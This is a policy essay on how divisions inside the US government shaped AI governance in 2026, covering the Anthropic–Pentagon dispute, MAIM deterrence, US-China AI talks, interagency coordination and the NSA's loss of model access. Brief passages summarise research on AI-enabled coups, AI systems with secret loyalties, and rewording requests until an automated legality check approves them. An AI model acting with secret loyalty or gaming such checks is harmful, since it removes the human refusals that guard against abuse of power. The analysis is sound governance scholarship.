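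### What a developer's refusal can achieve

A developer that distrusts governments may hope to restrain them through its own usage rules or by refusing to sell. The clearest example is from February 2026, when Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business rather than drop its limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The refusal kept Anthropic from consenting to those uses, but it did not necessarily restrain the government.

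By the time Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon failed, OpenAI had its own agreement with the department. One company's refusal denies the state a capability only if every other company that could supply it refuses too. Suppose five could, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or one in three.

Assuming that developers decide independently overstates how likely they are to refuse. Once the government has punished the first company to refuse, the others will probably be more willing to agree.

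A company that stops working with one department may still have its models used elsewhere in the government. The NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department was excluding the company. Agencies can buy through resellers and contractors, and the June memorandum on national security directed them to set up exchanges for sharing models with each other. Limits that a developer negotiated with one agency might not apply when another agency uses the model.

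Better contracts can fix part of this. A developer can name the offices that may use a copy, forbid them to pass it on, and state that the developer's limits bind anyone who receives it. It can also train the limits into the model, so that every copy has them. But that kind of control worried the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that a supplier's power to shape a model's behaviour can count as a supply chain risk. Making the limits more effective against every agency therefore gives a military customer more reason to distrust the supplier.

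Usage rules can still restrain the office that signed them, and a public refusal can start a debate that officials would rather avoid. But these rules are a poor substitute for a law that binds every agency.

### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a deterrence arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with military force if those failed. They present this sabotage as part of a balance that "may soon exist between major powers", similar to nuclear deterrence, and say they do not advocate such attacks.

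For the balance to hold, each state's intelligence services must notice a dangerous project, and its leaders must agree that the project has gone too far. The leaders must also be able to start, limit and call off an attack. The threatened government must be able to stop the project, which may belong to a private company or to an agency that wants to continue.

Some of these steps are easier when the state is made up of separate organisations. If three intelligence agencies each independently have a 60 percent chance of spotting a secret project, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Restraint is harder, because every organisation that can attack must hold back. If four such organisations each independently have a 5 percent chance of exceeding their orders during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

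The danger is real, even though those probabilities are invented. Kennedy had trouble controlling the Navy during the Cuban missile crisis, and the US military's 2008 attack on an extremist website disrupted hundreds of unrelated servers. An attack on a data centre could spread in the same way, and the victim might not believe the damage was a mistake.

A rival also has to work out what a government intends. In June 2026, Washington withdrew two of the most capable American models from all foreigners, a few months after the Pentagon had ordered its staff to adopt new models within 30 days. The evidence suggests that different departments were dealing with different problems, but a Chinese analyst could have read both moves as part of a secret plan to pull ahead. Under this kind of deterrence, that reading could help start an attack.

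*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but raises objections that would apply even if each state were a single actor. It expects sabotage to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently, and warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

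The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests a partial fix. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and physical locks on many weapons help enforce the rule. Governments could likewise require the leader's personal approval for any attack on a foreign AI project, and use a direct line to rivals to explain accidents. But several agencies may have cyberattack tools, which cost far less than a warhead and are easier to copy and hide. Central approval would make an unauthorised attack less likely, though a rival would have little way to check that the rule exists. The proposal therefore identifies a real incentive for states to hold back, but governments should not rely on it as much as they rely on nuclear deterrence.

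### Agreements and the commitment Bessent described

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a series of international agreements to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he wanted countries to start with small promises that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check each other's compliance, and finally a global alert system. Each step requires more of a government than the last. Checking a ban would require particular departments to open their laboratories, and an alert system would depend on agencies admitting their own accidents.

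American and Chinese officials were already discussing something similar. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. President Trump, meanwhile, told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Xi Jinping's state visit ended on 25 September with an agreement on regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super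 intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*; the Chinese text does not use the new term.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention any such agreement.

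| Date in 2026 | Speaker or document | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Trump, in a post before the summit | Wants to leave AI "exactly where it is"; calls this China's position too |
| 26 September | Xinhua's list of outcomes | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents; a separate crisis memorandum between the two militaries |
| 19 November | Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Xi calls for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control" |
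| 20 November | Bessent, on CNBC | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions |

Bessent described the commitment in several ways during the interview. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target in a battle that a general had ordered would break the first version but might comply with the other two.

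The difference matters because the Pentagon fought over nearly the same question in February, when Anthropic, one of its suppliers, insisted on its limit on autonomous weapons. Under the broadest version of Bessent's commitment, the United States has promised China something close to what the Pentagon refused to promise Anthropic. The narrower versions would require little change, since commanders already decide whether to launch major operations.

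Bessent runs the Treasury and has no authority over the armed forces. Trump does, and could turn the commitment into a military order. On the Chinese side, the reported AI talks also went through economic officials, and the commerce ministry announced them. When governments met in Spain in February to discuss military AI, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department led China's delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, rather than to either ministry.

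So Trump and Xi could probably have committed their armies, and Bessent may have described accurately what they said. Short official summaries often leave things out, and the Chinese account also mentions an "action plan" for relations between the two countries, which might eventually include the commitment. Still, a television interview is not enough for an officer to know what the rule permits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted eight days later that neither side had explained how it would work.

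Roytburg saw the September talks as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy did not match. That is true, but it does not prove that the government was divided, because a single leader might attack regulation in public and negotiate in private, either to please supporters or to get a better deal. The positions are also less contradictory than they sound. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump again turned down worldwide rules on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but a government can reject such rules and still agree to warn a rival about accidents.

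The related dispute over chip exports is better evidence of division. Bessent had openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips, and he played down the disagreement in the same CNBC interview. China's negotiators could reasonably wonder which secretary's view would prevail.

Putting the November commitment in writing would fix many of its problems. The text would have to define a major military action and, if the two governments mean different things by "super intelligence", specify whether the rule also covers ordinary AI. Hegseth and the Central Military Commission would have to issue matching orders. Each government would also need to decide who must report incidents through the incident channel, since the Treasury might be the last to learn of an accident the NSA caused while testing a model.

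### When a unitary model is good enough

Treating a government as one actor saves a lot of work. If each of the nine American bodies that deal most with AI security either supports or opposes a measure, there are 2⁹, or 512, possible line-ups. An analyst who tried to follow them all would probably predict less well than one who asked what the president wanted. Krasner's criticism of Allison supports this shortcut, as do some events of 2026. At least a dozen agencies stopped using Claude or began to stop within days of Trump's order, and a single letter took Fable 5 offline.

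In both cases the leadership was largely united, officials believed the matter was urgent, and each agency or company could comply without waiting for the others. Under those conditions a unitary model predicts well in the short term but less well over longer periods. A court blocked Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products after 27 days, and a few weeks later Bessent's Treasury sought the company's help.

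There is also a legal reason to treat the state as one actor. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. An international court held Norway to the promise in 1933, although the two countries had signed no treaty on it. Other countries could hardly make agreements if a government could escape them by citing a disagreement between its ministries. The law therefore treats the state as one so that governments can be held responsible, whether or not their officials cooperate.

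The assumption that a state acts as one can come close to the truth, as it does for the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision, and both governments included this in their written accounts. An American president already makes the decision alone, so Biden was promising something within the president's own control. By contrast, Bessent's commitment, in its broadest form, would cover choices that thousands of officers make with equipment from many suppliers.

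## Coordinating agencies, and reasons to keep them divided

American law creates much of the overlap among agencies. The average statute gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to a 2016 study cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Congress can merge agencies that overlap, or keep them separate and require them to work together.

Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that coordinating agencies often works better than merging them. One of their examples is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 and which took in more than forty existing agencies. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that disputes over drug investigations had continued after the reorganisation. Investigators risked duplicating each other's work and endangering officers.

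### Six tools and their veto points

Several tools in the table are decades old, but the duty to warn and the board for model access are proposals. The board would copy the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which covers software flaws.

| Tool | How it would work for frontier models | New veto point |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency fixed in statute | A law puts one agency in charge and says which powers the others give up | The lead agency |
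| Mandatory consultation | An office must ask other agencies before it acts | None if it only has to listen; each consulted agency if it needs their consent |
| Duty to warn | Before restricting a model that other agencies use, an office tells them and waits a few hours for replies | None, although the wait could delay an order |
| Joint contract terms | Agencies and a developer agree in advance on who keeps access in an emergency | Any agency that has to sign |
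| Equities process for model access | A standing board of users, testers and regulators decides on restrictions | The board |
| Central White House office | One office reviews planned orders and settles disputes | That office |

Consultation rules range from weak to strong. American pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consult other agencies before it registers a product, but does not require it to. When the EPA writes regulations under the same law, it must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views. If they reply within 30 days, it must publish their comments and its answer. The commission that licenses hydropower projects can reject other agencies' recommendations only if it finds that they conflict with its legal duties. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste until the EPA agrees.

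Consultation also has to happen early. The agency responsible for approving offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had apparently made its decisions before the government's ocean scientists raised environmental concerns. Freeman and Rossi recommend that agencies form joint teams at the start and set aside money for the staff they consult.

The history of permits for power lines shows what written agreements between agencies can achieve and how long they can take. Companies that wanted to build across federal land needed approval from several agencies, so in 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate them. The next year, nine agencies signed an agreement that put Energy in the lead. It had little effect, and companies still went from one agency to the next. After months of negotiation, a second agreement in 2009 set deadlines, required one shared record and gave the lead to the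 departments that managed the land.

Freeman and Rossi credit the second agreement with preventing duplicated work. But that agreement was less than three years old when they wrote, and Freeman had worked in the White House in 2009 and 2010 on some of the policies they describe. The first agreement offers a clearer lesson, which is that naming a lead agency may change very little.

Some coordination takes almost no resources. Career officials from several departments met regularly over lunch for 25 years to share information and work on common problems. Such friendships are hard to create by law, but a phone call between two officials who know each other can prevent a mistake that a formal process would catch too late.

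### What would have kept the NSA's access

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 for everyone, including the NSA. Commerce could easily have known that the NSA used Anthropic's models. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

A lead agency would probably have made no difference unless the law also limited Commerce's export powers. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write CAISI into law and give it "interagency levers". Those levers would have helped in June only if they included a say over export orders. If the law had instead given the NSA sole power to restrict models, it would presumably have protected its own access. But it could also have shielded a model it wanted from regulators with good reasons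 to restrict it.

According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), the White House did ask the NSA to help review the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the NSA replied that it believed the bypass was possible. That answer helped prompt the order. No account describes anyone asking which government teams relied on Mythos 5. Consultation would have protected the NSA only if the rules had required officials to ask that too.

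Requiring other agencies' consent might not have helped either. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could later put such models in a temporary category of its export control list. Commerce needs the Pentagon and the State Department to agree before it adds anything there. The NSA would have depended on Hegseth, who had welcomed the shutdown.

A duty to warn would have had a better chance. The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. to demand that it take the models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The letter arrived more than four hours later. Commerce could have warned other agencies at 1 p.m. and given them two hours to reply without delaying the order. The NSA could then have asked for the kind of exemption that Commerce gave "trusted partners" two weeks later.

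The duty would have to cover private "is informed" letters explicitly, because an agency may not learn of one until it loses its own access. Warnings can also leak, and an attacker who hears that a model is about to go offline may hurry to use it. Commerce could reduce that risk by telling one cleared official in each agency. Even with a warning, Commerce could ignore an agency's reply, and Anthropic might still have shut the model down for everyone as a precaution.

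The most reliable protection would have been a contract giving the NSA its own copy of the model, maintained by American staff. The order did not bar Americans, so the NSA could have kept using the model without an exemption. Several agencies could have shared the cost. But if the contract had needed the Pentagon's signature, it might never have existed, since the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's products.

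A board for model access would probably have noticed the NSA's dependence if the agency had its own seat. The existing board for software flaws meets monthly, but one for models would have to be able to meet within hours. It would also need a rule for when members cannot agree in time. One option is to let the restriction take effect for the public while federal users keep their access until the board decides. That would be a mistake if the danger came from the government's own use, so the office imposing the restriction should be able to ask for an exception.

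The White House was already involved. The talks lasted about 24 hours, according to Politico reporting relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, and included Cairncross, whose office exists to coordinate cyber policy. The group apparently had no list of which agencies used each model, and another coordinator without such a list could have made the same mistake.

White House staff also change quickly. A week after the order, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described an AI team taking shape "on the fly" as one senior adviser stepped back and another prepared to leave. An office like this can settle a dispute quickly when the president supports it, but the written record of who uses which AI systems should not depend on its staff.

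On this one test, the duty to warn offers the most benefit relative to its burden, and the separate copy offers the most protection. The NSA lost at most a few weeks of work, which would not justify giving six agencies a veto over emergency orders. The loss still mattered because that same month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months, as Defense One reported.

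### The case for keeping agencies apart

In April the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos because the Pentagon's exclusion of the company had not reached every part of the department. An efficient central coordinating office might also have ended that access.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He described a flight that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought that reformers who cut duplication from government were removing the same kind of protection. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

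Having several agencies do the same job protects against failure only if they can fail separately. Two agencies that use the same frontier model to search for software flaws may both miss the same one. Officials, unlike mechanical parts, can also change their behaviour when they know that somebody else is doing the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that have their own aims and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs, but several agencies may achieve less than one if each leaves the work to the others.

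Landau was mainly concerned with error, while the lawyer Neal Katyal was concerned with abuse of power. In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Katyal argued that Congress had largely stopped checking the president after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the executive branch needed checks of its own. Under his proposal, agencies with overlapping duties would have to persuade each other, career officials would have stronger job protection, and agencies would report more to Congress. Katyal had just won a Supreme Court case against President Bush's military commissions, so he was not a neutral observer, but he knew from experience how weak the internal checks had been.

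Katyal also wanted an impartial official to settle legal disputes between agencies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does this now, but it also advises the president, which gives it a reason to tell the president what he wants to hear. If the NSA and Commerce had disagreed over whether export law covers remote use of a model, that office could have made the final decision.

Jon Michaels, in *An Enduring Evolving Separation of Powers*, sees rivalry inside the administrative state as a way to restore the American founders' design. As power moved from Congress to agencies, he argues, rival institutions within government began to provide some of the checks the three branches had provided before.

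In 1971 President Nixon's White House counsel, John Dean, wrote a memo on using federal machinery "to screw our political enemies". Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts that the leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused to audit people on the resulting list. Because the president needed their cooperation, their refusal limited what he could do. This protection was far from perfect, as a special IRS unit had been collecting files on thousands of activists and organisations since 1969.

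*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader with AI systems that do their work might need far fewer of them. The paper warns about systems made loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

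Suppose an abuse of power needs the help of 50 officials, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

If an obedient AI system replaces 45 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Real officials influence each other, so one refusal may encourage others, or fear may keep all of them from refusing. The figures still show why automating routine government work could remove a safeguard that nobody designed.

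Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) shows how well-meant rules could make this worse. To use AI lawfully, an agency must turn broad laws into fixed tests that approve some actions and flag others. The tests and their records make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but a later leader inherits them and can keep rewording a request until it passes. In Peterson's mathematical model, once review has deterred blatant violations, making it more uniform and easier to audit can increase the danger.

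Peterson's argument is theoretical, but it applies directly to systems that agencies share. If every agency used the same AI tool to check whether its actions were legal, someone who learned how to get one improper request approved could do the same across the government. Different reviewers in different agencies would be slower and less consistent, but harder to fool in the same way. Agencies can share contract terms and lists of users without sharing the tool that checks legality.

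### Divisions that protect and divisions that confuse

Keeping agencies separate protects the public if merging them would remove an independent judgment. For example, an agency that tests a model has less reason to slant its findings if it neither uses the model for spying nor decides who may buy it. CAISI is closer to being such a tester than the NSA is, though the halt on CAISI's publications showed how little protection it has.

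Courts provide a stronger but often slower check. Judge Lin's injunction against the president's February order took 27 days, while the June export order lasted only 18 days. Courts are therefore less able to stop abuses that end quickly.

Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse from inside departments and report to both Congress and the department's head. They cannot reverse decisions, but they have access to documents that outsiders don't. The NSA's inspector general, for example, could check whether the agency designates models as "covered" because they are dangerous or because its analysts want early access.

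Other divisions provide no such check. Developers gained nothing from a secret framework that left them unsure whom to call, nor did the British public benefit when two departments drafted an AI strategy without saying which was responsible for it. Naming one contact office or one owner would not have removed any independent tester, judge or auditor, and neither would telling the NSA that its model is about to go offline.

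### When a president ignores the rules

The strongest reason to doubt all these rules is that a president may override or ignore them. Lutnick reportedly acted at President Trump's direction in June, so an objection from another agency might have achieved nothing. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again. Liberal Currents' *Reconstructing the Executive Branch* cites a longer list of such actions to argue that neither law nor custom can fully restrain an "unbound" president.

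This is a serious objection to relying on internal rules against a determined president. It is much weaker against a duty to warn, because the NSA's loss of access looks like an oversight. Officials who want to avoid a mistake will usually follow a simple procedure that helps them.

Katyal accepted that presidents should be able to override internal checks, since speed can matter in an emergency. In the longer essay *Internal separation of powers*, he argued that modest checks could still deter abuse if agencies had to report to Congress, because an override would then hurt the president politically. But this relies on Congress, and Katyal's case for internal checks began with a Congress that was not doing its job. He partly answered this problem by proposing that the minority party also be able to hold hearings.

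Judges can also enforce requirements written into a statute. Judge Lin could find the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic unlawful partly because Congress had required specific findings before such a designation. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a similar law, so the protection depends on how judges apply these requirements. Officials also need job protection, because overlap between agencies is of little use if officials fear that disagreement will end their careers.

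Stronger coordination rules raise the opposite problem. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that coordination required by statute may blur who is accountable and insulate agencies from the president, whom voters can remove as they cannot remove an interagency board. Congress could partly meet both objections by letting the president override a warning or a board's decision only in a signed order that gives reasons and goes to the relevant committees. Under this rule, a president could still cut off the NSA but would have to do so knowingly.
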